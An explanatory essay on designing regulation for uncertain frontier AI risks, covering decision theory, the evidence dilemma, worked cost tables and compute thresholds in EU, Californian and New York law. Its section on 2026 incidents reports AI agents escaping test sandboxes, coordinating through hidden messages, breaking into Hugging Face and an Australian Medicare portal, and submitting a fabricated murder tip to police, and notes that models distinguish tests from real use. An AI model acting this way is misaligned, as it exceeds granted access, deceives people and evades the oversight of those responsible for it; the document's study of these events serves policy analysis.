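# Designing regulation for AI risks that may never materialise

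## What makes a risk that may never happen hard to regulate?

AI governance covers the laws, company policies and public institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it deals with harms that people already suffer, such as fraud with cloned voices. A smaller part deals with events that have never happened, such as an amateur building a biological weapon with a chatbot's guidance, or an AI system that its operators can no longer stop. These worries centre on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies that build them. Some specialists expect such events within years, while others think they will never happen. Because leaving the law unchanged is also a choice, legislatures have to decide what to do before specialists agree.

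### Events with a track record and events without one

Around 40,000 people die on American roads each year. The number changes little from year to year, so an insurer can price a policy and a transport department can estimate how many lives a lower speed limit would save, even though neither knows who will crash. The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), kept the word "risk" for cases like this, where people can measure the odds, and used "uncertainty" for cases where they can't. Most writing on AI uses "risk" for both.

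An event with no precedent falls under Knight's uncertainty, and a few years without it are weak evidence about its probability. Suppose the event has the same chance, p, of happening in any year, and has not happened in the four years since the chatbot ChatGPT brought general-purpose AI to a mass public. The probability of four such years is (1 − p)⁴, which is one in sixteen, or about 6%, if p is 50%. The usual statistical standard rejects a hypothesis only when the data would have had less than a 5% chance of arising under it, so four years without the event do not rule out an even chance of disaster every year. They are also compatible with no chance at all.

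Even this calculation is too optimistic, because it assumes the chance stays the same even though the models change every few months. Forecasters therefore rely on expert judgement, laboratory experiments and reasoning about how an attack or accident might unfold, and these often lead to different conclusions.

### Two ways to be wrong

A government that has to act on such forecasts can make the mistake of regulating a danger that was not coming or failing to regulate one that was. For a single warning, the corresponding errors are a false alarm, when the event was never coming, and a miss, when the event arrives without a timely warning.

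Needless rules and missing rules harm different people. Needless rules cost companies money and staff time, delay useful products, and weigh most on small firms that can't spread the cost of compliance. If a needed rule is missing when the risk materialises, the harm falls on the victims.

With the same evidence, a government that demands less proof before acting will catch more real dangers but also regulate more imaginary ones. Demanding more proof has the opposite effect, so only better evidence can reduce both kinds of error.

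Ordinary feedback helps very little in regulating a risk that may never happen. The owner of a smoke alarm learns within weeks whether it goes off for burnt toast, but a government that passes a rule against AI-assisted weapons could wait thirty years without learning whether the rule was needless, because it can't tell whether an event that hasn't happened yet ever will.

### The evidence dilemma, and an older one

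The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on more than 100 experts and advisers, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may bring in measures that don't work or that do harm, and that then become hard to remove, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

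Evidence is slow to arrive partly because AI systems are hard to test. Bengio and colleagues report that tests before release do not reliably predict how a model performs afterwards, and that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. Developers also have commercial reasons to keep important information private. The resulting evidence is solid for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity, but much thinner for dangers that depend on future capabilities, where researchers rely on modelling, controlled experiments and theory.

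The review's dates illustrate the difficulty. It appeared in February 2026 and covered evidence published before December 2025. It reported that AI agents, which are models that carry out long sequences of actions on a computer by themselves, could at that point reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By July 2026, agents at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, were breaking into another company's servers.

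David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change its course cheaply, but they don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission in the early years of the motor car, which thought the car's worst problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads.

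Frontier AI is already becoming harder to regulate. Bengio and colleagues estimate that it has almost a billion users and that planned spending on data centres runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. They also point out that a developer who publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, cannot recall them.

In Collingridge's dilemma, the technology becomes hard to change, which is a reason to regulate early. The evidence dilemma adds the risk that a bad rule also becomes hard to change, which is a reason to wait. Two legislators can therefore read the same evidence and vote in opposite ways if one fears a permanently bad law and the other fears a permanently bad technology.

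One objection to Collingridge's account is that people have sometimes known about a technology's harms early on. Doctors and public health researchers warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s, but American drivers could still buy it for ordinary cars until the mid-1990s, so ignorance was hardly the main obstacle. A defender of Collingridge can answer that every new technology attracts warnings, most of them wrong, and that identifying the correct ones in 1925 was harder than it looks now. Both points seem right, and both are relevant to AI, where there are many warnings and the companies they concern are rich.

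He advised decision-makers to prefer choices that they could detect as mistaken and easily reverse, rather than try to forecast better.

### What has happened by December 2026

Some of the feared AI events have already happened. The best-documented case began in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer where a company can run a model without giving it access to the outside world. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in training escaped their sandboxes in May and June, reached the internet and left one another messages in a shared software store. OpenAI rebuilt the store in early July, after an outage, and restarted its tests of the models' hacking ability. Within days the agents had set up their message board again.

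The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on those tasks looked for answers elsewhere and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, partly by exploiting previously unknown software flaws. They obtained limited private data. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's own security monitoring raised an alert only on 19 July, and the company made its involvement public two days later.

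No human had directed any of this, and it did not improve the agents' scores. OpenAI calls the episode a "warning shot". An internal team had already noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand what it meant.

A second OpenAI case came to light in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and texts that the government tabled in parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a retrospective review. It emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, nearly twelve weeks after the breach. The email went to an address meant for tip-offs from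 the public, and staff first saw it the next afternoon.

The harm was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the data "not particularly sensitive" in ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). That early report gives the prime minister's date for the breach, 18 July, but the tabled documents contradict it, and OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), places the access in June.

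On 9 October, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published its own list, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It covers four kinds of behaviour: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting round a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and rated these cases well below the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

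Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July the model Claude Haiku 4.5, while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, submitted an invented tip about an unsolved killing, posing as someone who might know about the case. Anthropic named none of the organisations involved, but the Philadelphia police spoke up. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that they criticised the company for taking two months to report it.

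Agents have already left their test environments, entered other people's systems and exploited unknown flaws, so "may never materialise" is the wrong description of this kind of risk. It is still unclear how often this happens, how bad it can get and how soon anyone notices. The known cases are probably an undercount, since they came to light largely because companies searched their own records, in Australia's case months afterwards. They also come mostly from training and testing, and the OpenAI cases involved models running with reduced safeguards, so they are a poor guide to how often the products the public uses would do the same.

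There is no public record of anyone building a mass-casualty weapon with AI help. But Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out the possibility that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. It is hard to assess how far practical obstacles, such as getting hold of materials, would still stop a novice.

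No one has permanently lost control of an AI system either. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", and they judged that the systems of 2025 lacked the capabilities for it. OpenAI's agents arguably operated outside anyone's control for several days in July, but they did not meet the full definition, because OpenAI began stopping the runs once it understood what was happening and later quarantined the main model's weights.

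People disagree about how much small incidents reveal about large ones. Some think the July incident already contained most of the ingredients of a catastrophe (unauthorised access, coordination between agents, slow detection) and lacked only a worse target and a more capable model. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) lean this way in *Trust but Verify*, a study of California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and expect such incidents to become more frequent and more consequential. Others think agents that cheat on a test are a familiar security problem, which companies can fix with better isolation and monitoring, and that the record contains no evidence of a system that would resist being switched off. The 2026 cases should somewhat raise anyone's estimate of the chance of a lasting loss of control, since they remove one reason for thinking it impossible. They provide almost no evidence about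 the risk from biological weapons, where the obstacles are different.

### Four tools for deciding later

Collingridge advised keeping decisions correctable, and four practical ways of doing so matter most for AI. Each lets a government or company settle part of a decision now and leave the rest until it knows more.

A trigger-based rule is one that lawmakers write in advance but that takes effect only when an observable condition, the trigger, occurs. Many towns have one for droughts, which bans residents from watering their lawns if the reservoir drops below a set level. That level is the threshold. For AI, the threshold could be an amount of computing power used in training or a score on a test of dangerous abilities.

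Under a sunset clause, a rule applies from the start but expires on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. A review clause is milder because it only requires someone to re-examine the rule by a certain date, and the rule stays in force whatever they find.

Some preparations consist of people, such as a standing body, which is a permanent commission, panel or agency that watches a risk and can advise or act on it. A fire station is an everyday example, and the town pays its crew even in months without fires.

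A conditional commitment, or if-then commitment, is a promise to take a stated action if a stated condition is met. For example, a shop might promise to refund the difference if a customer finds the same kettle cheaper elsewhere. A conditional commitment resembles a trigger-based rule, except that the party making the promise chooses the terms, which may or may not be legally binding. AI companies put theirs in safety frameworks, documents that set out which safeguards the company must add if a model has certain capabilities.

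## When is it worth preparing for an unlikely event?

Each of the four tools costs something even if the feared event never happens. To decide whether a precaution is worth its cost, economists usually compare that cost with the expected loss it prevents, which is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of losing £1,000 is an expected loss of £100, so a lock that removes the risk is worth buying at £60 but not at £150.

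### One event and three choices

Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening and would do $100 billion of damage. A government that does nothing has an expected loss of $5 billion. If it instead pays $2 billion now to prepare, the event would do only $20 billion of damage. Its expected cost is then $3 billion, which is the $2 billion it pays whether or not the event happens plus 5% of $20 billion. Preparing is the better choice, even though there is a 95% chance that the event won't happen.

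A standby rule postpones most of the spending. The government pays 0.5 to write the rule and watch for the trigger, and pays the 2 only if the trigger fires. Triggers are imperfect, so this example assumes that the trigger fires in 90% of the cases where the event is coming and in 10% of the cases where it isn't. It also assumes that the trigger fires early enough for the response to work as well as early preparation.

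| Part of the cost | Calculation | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the rule ready | 0.5 in every case | 0.50 |
| Responding when the trigger fires | 2 × 14% of cases | 0.28 |
| Damage from events the trigger catches | 20 × 4.5% of cases | 0.90 |
| Damage from events it misses | 100 × 0.5% of cases | 0.50 |
| Total | | 2.18 |

The standby rule is the cheapest of the three choices, at 2.18, but if the trigger catches fewer than about 69% of real events, the government does better to prepare at once. False alarms matter much less, because each costs only the 2 spent on the response, while a missed event costs 78 more than a caught one. Even if the trigger fired in half of the cases where nothing was coming, the rule would cost 2.94, still slightly less than early preparation.

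In 1,000 such situations, the event is coming in 50, and the trigger fires in 45 of them. It also fires in 95 of the other 950, so 95 of its 140 alarms, about two in three, are false. Anyone who judged the rule by its share of false alarms would probably want to scrap it. The cost comparison leaves out the loss of trust that false alarms can cause, but each one would have to do about 8.6 of extra harm, more than four times the price of the response, before early preparation became cheaper.

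### The value of not deciding yet

The standby rule wins because the government learns something before it spends most of the money. In the 1970s economists worked out what such learning is worth when a decision is irreversible. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) shows that when people can convert natural places to other uses but cannot restore them, and do not yet know their future value, society should convert them more slowly than if it knew that value for certain. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

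To see why, suppose that in the worked example the event can happen only if a company releases a certain product, which is worth 6 to society. Releasing it now brings an expected loss of 5, so an ordinary comparison favours release, with a net gain of 1. But suppose a year of testing would reveal whether the event is coming, and the delay would reduce the benefit from 6 to 5. Society could then wait and release the product only if it proves safe, which happens in 95% of cases, for an average gain of 4.75. Waiting would remain the better choice unless the delay removed almost 5 of the 6.

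If a company could withdraw a product before it did any harm, it would have no reason to delay the release, but a developer can't withdraw a model after publishing its weights.

Opponents of early regulation use the same argument. In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025), who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, points out that a legislature also holds an option, because it can regulate now or keep its authority in reserve until it knows where the problems are. Passing a law uses up that option. Rinehart concludes that when technology develops faster than the law, waiting is often the best response.

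How long a government can reasonably wait depends on whether the harm is likely to arrive before the evidence about it. If a study will settle next year whether the 5% event is coming, and the government can still prepare then, waiting costs 22 in one case out of twenty, or 1.1 on average, against 3 for preparing now. But the event may arrive before the study is finished. If x is the chance of that, given that the event is coming at all, waiting costs 1.1 + 3.9x on average, and preparing now becomes cheaper once x passes 49%. The chapter on climate policy in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) finds the same pattern in a much more detailed model. Waiting can be best when people learn fast and the climate changes slowly, while early action has extra value when learning is slow and a tipping point may be near.

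Frontier AI looks closer to the second case. Its capabilities change within months, and an Australian agency took almost twelve weeks to learn that an AI agent had broken into its portal.

Waiting also helps only if the government can act once it learns whether the risk is real. Charlie Bullock (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, builds on this point in a proposal called "radical optionality", developed with Christoph Winter. Governments would avoid heavy restrictions for now but start at once on reporting requirements, whistleblower protection and hiring technical experts. The institute's *Radical Optionality* rests partly on the premise that building this capacity takes years, so a government that starts after the danger is clear will be too late. Rinehart would answer that American regulators already have many tools, including consumer protection law, the power to recall products and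 more than 500 federal rules, standards and other documents relevant to AI.

In the example's terms, Rinehart thinks the government already has a standby rule, while Bullock thinks it still has to pay the 0.5. The 2026 incidents favour Bullock's view, since no regulator uncovered them using its existing powers.

### Does the prospect of learning justify acting sooner?

Many treaties contain a precautionary principle, under which governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay affordable measures against serious and irreversible damage. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) examines whether standard economics supports this principle. It compares two societies with the same beliefs about a danger, only one of which expects to learn more from research, and considers whether that society should take more precautions today.

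In their model, people consume a good over two periods, and the good may turn out to be toxic. The damage depends on the total they have consumed, minus whatever has decayed in between. Research results arrive between the periods. They pull the decision in two directions:

- A society that will know more can adjust its later consumption to the facts. It can expect to be better off, so it has less reason to make sacrifices now.
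- Because it will react to the news, its future also becomes more variable. Careful people set something aside against a variable future, and here they do it by consuming less of the suspect good today.

Gollier and colleagues found that the second effect outweighs the first only if "prudence" is more than twice risk aversion. Risk aversion measures how strongly someone dislikes a gamble, and prudence measures how strongly they respond to a riskier future by saving more. If v is the function that turns consumption into wellbeing, risk aversion is −v″/v′, prudence is −v‴/v″, and the condition is −v‴/v″ > −2v″/v′. For the functions economists use most, this means relative risk aversion must be below 1. Someone whose relative risk aversion is exactly 1 is indifferent to an even bet that would double or halve their consumption. With these functions, the condition therefore holds only for people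 who would want to take that bet, and most people would probably refuse it. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of relative risk aversion ranging from 0.1 to 100.

They then added irreversibility by assuming that nobody can remove the toxic stock faster than it decays. This constraint always favours caution. In their simulation with a risk aversion of 0.5, better research cut first-period consumption from 10 to 4 without the constraint and to less than 2 with it. When they raised risk aversion to 2, the two effects worked in opposite directions, and better research sometimes lowered early consumption and sometimes raised it.

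In a model by the economist Charles Kolstad, emissions controls are irreversible, so a society that cuts emissions this year must cut them at least as much next year. Under that assumption, precaution is no longer the best policy.

These results show that uncertainty and irreversibility alone don't prove that early regulation is right. Anyone who argues for early AI rules on the basis of irreversibility has to show that the harm would be harder to undo than the rule. The results don't show that precaution is a mistake, since in the worked example preparing now beats doing nothing even if nobody will ever learn anything more.

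Gollier and Treich (2020), in *Precautionary principle*, list another possible justification: people dislike gambles with unknown odds more than gambles with known ones. They also warn that interest groups can exploit a lack of evidence, for instance to protect domestic industries from competition.

### A model of slow adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this kind of reasoning to technologies such as generative AI. In its model, each of many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage, and some of them can't switch back.

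Society initially believes that a disaster is coming with probability μ. If one is coming, it arrives at a rate λ per year, so μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ) while no disaster occurs. In one illustration, μ starts at 20% and λ is 5% a year, so a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive. After four years without a disaster, μ has fallen only to 17%, and after 20 years to about 8%.

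A sector should switch to the new technology once the yearly gain exceeds the expected loss. The expected loss is the chance of a disaster at that moment, times the chance of being stuck with the technology, times the cost of being stuck. The least dangerous sectors go first, and the others follow as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, assuming damage of one to five times a sector's output and a 50% chance of being stuck.

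If it grows by 3.8%, adoption takes almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman call this result surprising and give two reasons for it. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. And when growth is fast, most of the benefit lies far in the future, so delaying adoption by a few years loses little of it.

Private companies would adopt the technology faster than this, because they count only the part of the damage that falls on them. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. Disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A separate tax for each sector would correct both problems, but setting it requires detailed knowledge of the damage. A cruder policy is to bar the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date and leave the others unrestricted. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that, in their model,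 some version of this policy is always better than no regulation.

The 40- and 60-year figures depend on the model's assumptions. If the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, faster growth speeds up adoption. The paper also acknowledges that early use may teach society how to use a technology safely, which would favour some experiments, and that faster adoption may be best if rules can prevent misuse directly. However, the model keeps the rate λ constant although AI systems keep changing. Confidence should probably grow more slowly than in the model, which would favour slower adoption.

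*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) also considers the speed of development. It starts from the problem that nobody knows how productive safety research will be. If a government limits the risk it will accept, development may therefore finish later than planned, and if it sets a deadline instead, the risk may rise.

### Can anyone trust the 5%?

In a survey, AI experts gave a median estimate of about 10% for existential risk. Acemoglu and Lensman doubled this to 20% to include lesser disasters. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think such estimates should not guide policy at all.

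*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) examines how a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic. Car insurers count similar cases from the past, but nothing in the past resembles human extinction through AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because they understand the physics, but no comparable theory covers technological progress or governance. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, AI experts gave a median estimate of 3% for extinction through AI by 2100, while forecasters with a record of accuracy gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more.

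A good track record doesn't show that a forecaster's estimates of rare dangers are reliable, because someone can greatly exaggerate those dangers and still look excellent for a whole career. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a perfect forecaster and a rival who is equally good except that they never give a probability below 1%. An observer would need around a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart reliably under one common scoring method, and a trillion under another.

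Their conclusion is partly about political legitimacy. They argue that the state in a liberal democracy shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that a ban on openly released models would do that. But they support government measures that help even if the risk is negligible.

Aryeh Englander, a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI Snake Oil, objected that uncertainty weakens the arguments on both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and it is hard to see how they know that if forecasts are worthless.

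In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, published on the law and national security website Lawfare, law professor Tokson (2024) argues that governments have never waited for exact numbers. They have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification with rough estimates. Tokson concedes that the uncertainty about AI is greater, but thinks people can use experience to estimate parts of the problem: how often AI already surpasses humans at particular tasks, how often systems pursue the wrong goal, and how often a more capable species has wiped out a weaker one. They can then multiply these figures to estimate the overall risk.

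But multiplying the three parts also compounds their errors. If each part could be three times too high or too low, the product could be 27 times too high or too low. Two people using this method could then differ more than a hundredfold, which is the kind of disagreement Narayanan and Kapoor complain about. The argument about law is more persuasive, because their principle about controversial beliefs, taken literally, would rule out much ordinary regulation.

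Tokson also recommends maximin, a rule under which policymakers choose the option with the best worst case, without estimating probabilities. In the worked example, the worst case is 100 if the government does nothing and 22 if it prepares now, so maximin favours preparing. But it would still favour preparing if the event had a one-in-a-billion chance, or if preparation cost 79 instead of 2. Tokson avoids this by limiting the rule to catastrophes with a "nontrivial" risk, but deciding which risks are trivial requires a rough probability.

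Howell (2024) argues in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* that risk management starts from a list of things that could go wrong, and that generative AI interacts with people in too many ways for anyone to write that list. In the worked example, there would be no event to attach the 5% to. Howell, who also writes for the American Enterprise Institute, accepts that some harm is inevitable and would rely on insurance, redress for victims and rules for specific uses.

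This argument is convincing for everyday products, where the harms are varied and mostly small enough to compensate, but less so for the dangers that worry people most. Years ago, experts listed AI-assisted weapons and escapes from test environments as risks, although nobody foresaw that agents would leave one another messages in a shared software store. And no insurer could pay for a catastrophe on the scale of a pandemic.

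### What survives without a trusted probability

A government that does not trust any estimate of an event's probability can still calculate how likely the event would have to be for a measure to be worth its cost. This break-even probability is the cost of the measure divided by the loss it would prevent. Preparing now costs 2 and prevents a loss of 80, so it is better than doing nothing if the probability is above 2.5%. The government only needs to judge whether the probability is above that threshold, not whether it is 5% or 15%.

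The standby rule, with its 90% trigger, is better than doing nothing if the event's probability is above about 1%, and better than preparing now if it is below about 13.5%. Estimates for AI span a wider range. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a sceptical group put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.1% and a worried group put it at 25%. The table applies these and other probabilities to the worked example.

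| Chance of the event | Do nothing | Standby rule | Prepare now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.73 | 2.02 |
| 1% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.20 |
| 5% | 5.00 | 2.18 | 3.00 |
| 25% | 25.00 | 8.10 | 7.00 |

The standby rule is not the cheapest choice at either extreme, but its cost is always close to the lowest. Decision theorists use "regret" to mean the difference between the cost of a choice and the cost of the best choice. Across the range from 0.1% to 25%, the worst regret is about 1.1 for the standby rule, 1.9 for preparing now and 18 for doing nothing. A government that wanted to minimise its worst regret would choose the standby rule without deciding which group was right. If it also took chances above about 34% seriously, it would prepare now.

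Economists already apply this method to AI. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) compares rules for sharing computing power between safety research and other uses, and picks the one with the smallest worst-case regret across thirteen sets of assumptions about how safety research works. This avoids having to estimate how likely each set is, but the sets themselves still contain probabilities. In the baseline, full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, a figure the sceptics would reject.

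Lohn suggests asking experts separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. Suppose someone has seen only three faces of a die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six faces has a star, and at most four do. Lohn calls these proportions Belief and Plausibility. A single probability doesn't show the gap between them. The sceptical and worried groups could agree exactly on the evidence for a catastrophe and still give estimates that differ 250-fold, because the sceptics see far more evidence against it. Policymakers would then learn more by examining the reasons for reassurance than by asking for another estimate.

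One weakness of break-even probabilities is that they fall as the imagined loss grows, so a large enough catastrophe can justify almost any precaution. If the loss in the example were 10,000 and preparation still cost 2 and prevented 80% of it, preparing would be worthwhile at a probability of 0.025%, and therefore even on the sceptics' estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely God's existence is.

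The calculation also assumes that the measure reduces the harm. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that limiting powerful AI to a few companies could make catastrophe more likely by creating single points of failure. If they are right, such a limit would not be worth imposing, however likely the catastrophe. Someone who rejects forecasts of disaster still has to judge whether a particular safeguard works, but tests and experience can often help.

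Cheap measures that clearly reduce harm are therefore worthwhile under most of the disputed probabilities, and expensive ones aren't. A restriction that reduced the loss from 100 to 20 but cost 10 would be worthwhile only if the chance of the event were above 12.5%, so the worried group would accept it and the sceptics would not. Narayanan and Kapoor have moved a little towards this view. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), they accept that precaution can be warranted, but want a stronger justification the more a measure restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, and the more it bypasses normal lawmaking.

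## What makes a good trigger for an AI rule?

The standby rule in the worked example beat early preparation only because its trigger caught most real events in time. The case for trigger-based rules in AI therefore depends on whether anyone can build an equally reliable trigger for events that have mostly never happened.

### The parts of a trigger

Suppose a town's drought rule starts when the reservoir falls below 40% full and ends when it is back at 60%. Even this simple rule has seven parts. The AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, also has a seven-part rule for the most capable models, based on the number of calculations, or floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train them.

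| Part | Drought rule | EU rule |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Water in the reservoir | Computing used in training |
| Threshold | 40% full | More than 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Who measures | The water company | The developer |
| Who decides | Nobody, the ban is automatic | The law presumes a risk, and the European Commission hears objections |
| Response | No lawn watering | Notice to the Commission, risk assessment, safeguards, incident reports |
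| Lead time | Weeks until the water runs out | From the notice until the model can do harm |
| Way back | Ban ends at 60% | Developer can ask the Commission to think again |

The two rules differ most in who does the measuring. A water company has little reason to misreport the level of a reservoir, but an AI developer measures its own model and has to pay for the response if the rule is triggered, which gives it a reason to misreport.

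The gap between 40% and 60% stops the ban from starting and ending with every shower of rain. AI rules need to be reversible for a different reason. Officials will hesitate to trigger a rule they can't lift, and a rule triggered by a false alarm becomes permanent if nobody can lift it.

The right threshold depends on how burdensome the response is. In the worked example the response imposed little burden, so an oversensitive trigger did little damage. The same trigger would be reckless if the response were to switch off a model that hundreds of millions of people use.

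### Computing used in training

Computing is a useful indicator because developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts. The AI Act requires them to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the Act's computing threshold or learning that they will cross it. No other AI trigger gives as much lead time or is as easy to check.

Crossing the European line creates only a presumption that a model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, and a developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the line, based on criteria that include the size of the training data, the model's autonomy and its reach. The Act presumes that reach is high once a model has 10,000 registered business users. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) objects that the Act doesn't explain how to weigh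 these criteria against one another.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets a threshold ten times higher, covering developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Its strictest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's RAISE Act at first also required a training cost of at least $100 million and covered distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate larger ones. In March 2026 New York dropped both provisions and adopted California's wording. Illinois uses the same threshold in SB 315, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026).

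These thresholds produce false alarms because they stay fixed while the industry grows. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI introduced the 10²⁶ threshold when no model on the market had reached it. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025. The Center for Data Innovation cites Epoch AI projections that roughly 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those 200 will be ordinary products by 2030.

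Training-compute thresholds miss models that become highly capable with little training compute. Developers can build such models through distillation, or by making reasoning models, which do much of their computing while answering each question. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several mathematics and coding tests. Epoch AI estimated that training R1's underlying model took between 3 and 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one.

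Two trends make a fixed compute threshold go out of date. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year, or tenfold in 17 to 20 months. The tenfold gap between the European and Californian thresholds therefore equals about a year and a half of growth. Epoch AI researchers also estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP to produce needs only 10²⁵ after a little over two years. Over time, a fixed threshold therefore covers models far behind the frontier and misses models with abilities that were at the frontier when lawmakers set it.

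A developer near a compute threshold can also avoid it by stopping just short or by distilling. How well this works depends largely on what the law counts. The European total includes the generation of synthetic training data and later fine-tuning, and California's includes fine-tuning, but New York dropped the clause that would have covered distilled models. The largest companies have little to gain from these tactics because they can't stay at the frontier while remaining below the threshold. The companies just behind them have the strongest incentive to try.

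### Where should the compute line be?

The Center for Data Innovation thinks the existing thresholds have no strong technical basis. It wants Congress to tell the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing office, to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, similarly argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between computing power and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast to support a fixed number, and that any threshold should at least change as the field does.

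In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look. They would base decisions about safeguards on better evidence about each model. This defence is strong when crossing the threshold places only a light burden on a company. In California, a company whose model crosses it but didn't need a closer look has to publish some documents and report certain incidents, so a misplaced threshold does limited harm. It would do far more if the company had to wait for a licence.

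A computing threshold still fails if a dangerous model falls below it, and attaching only light requirements to the threshold does not prevent that. The European approach handles this problem better in principle because the Commission can designate a model regardless of how much computing it used, provided it notices the model.

The AI Act already uses a moving definition, describing "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Carey points out that such a definition is circular and always refers to past models. It also depends on how a model ranks, not on how dangerous it is. If the twenty best models can all help a novice make a weapon, a rule for the top five misses fifteen of them. If none can, the rule still burdens the companies that made the top five.

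The Center's proposal avoids this if CAISI defines capabilities in absolute terms, but the definition then depends on tests, which have their own problems.

Governments also disagree about who should change the threshold. The Commission can change the European one by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. Carey expects it to use this power often. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from January 2027, but it can only recommend changes for the legislature to pass. The federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), as introduced in July 2026, would set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and let an official in the Commerce Department adjust it by rule (Restrepo 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*).

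Rapid updating suits a threshold that goes out of date within two years. But anyone who can raise the threshold quickly can also quickly release companies from their duties, with less public debate than a new law would get. A legislature could let officials lower the threshold, or extend the rule to models below it, but reserve for itself the power to raise it. A rule that covered too many models would then take longer to fix, which is acceptable only while the duties stay light.

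### Tested capability

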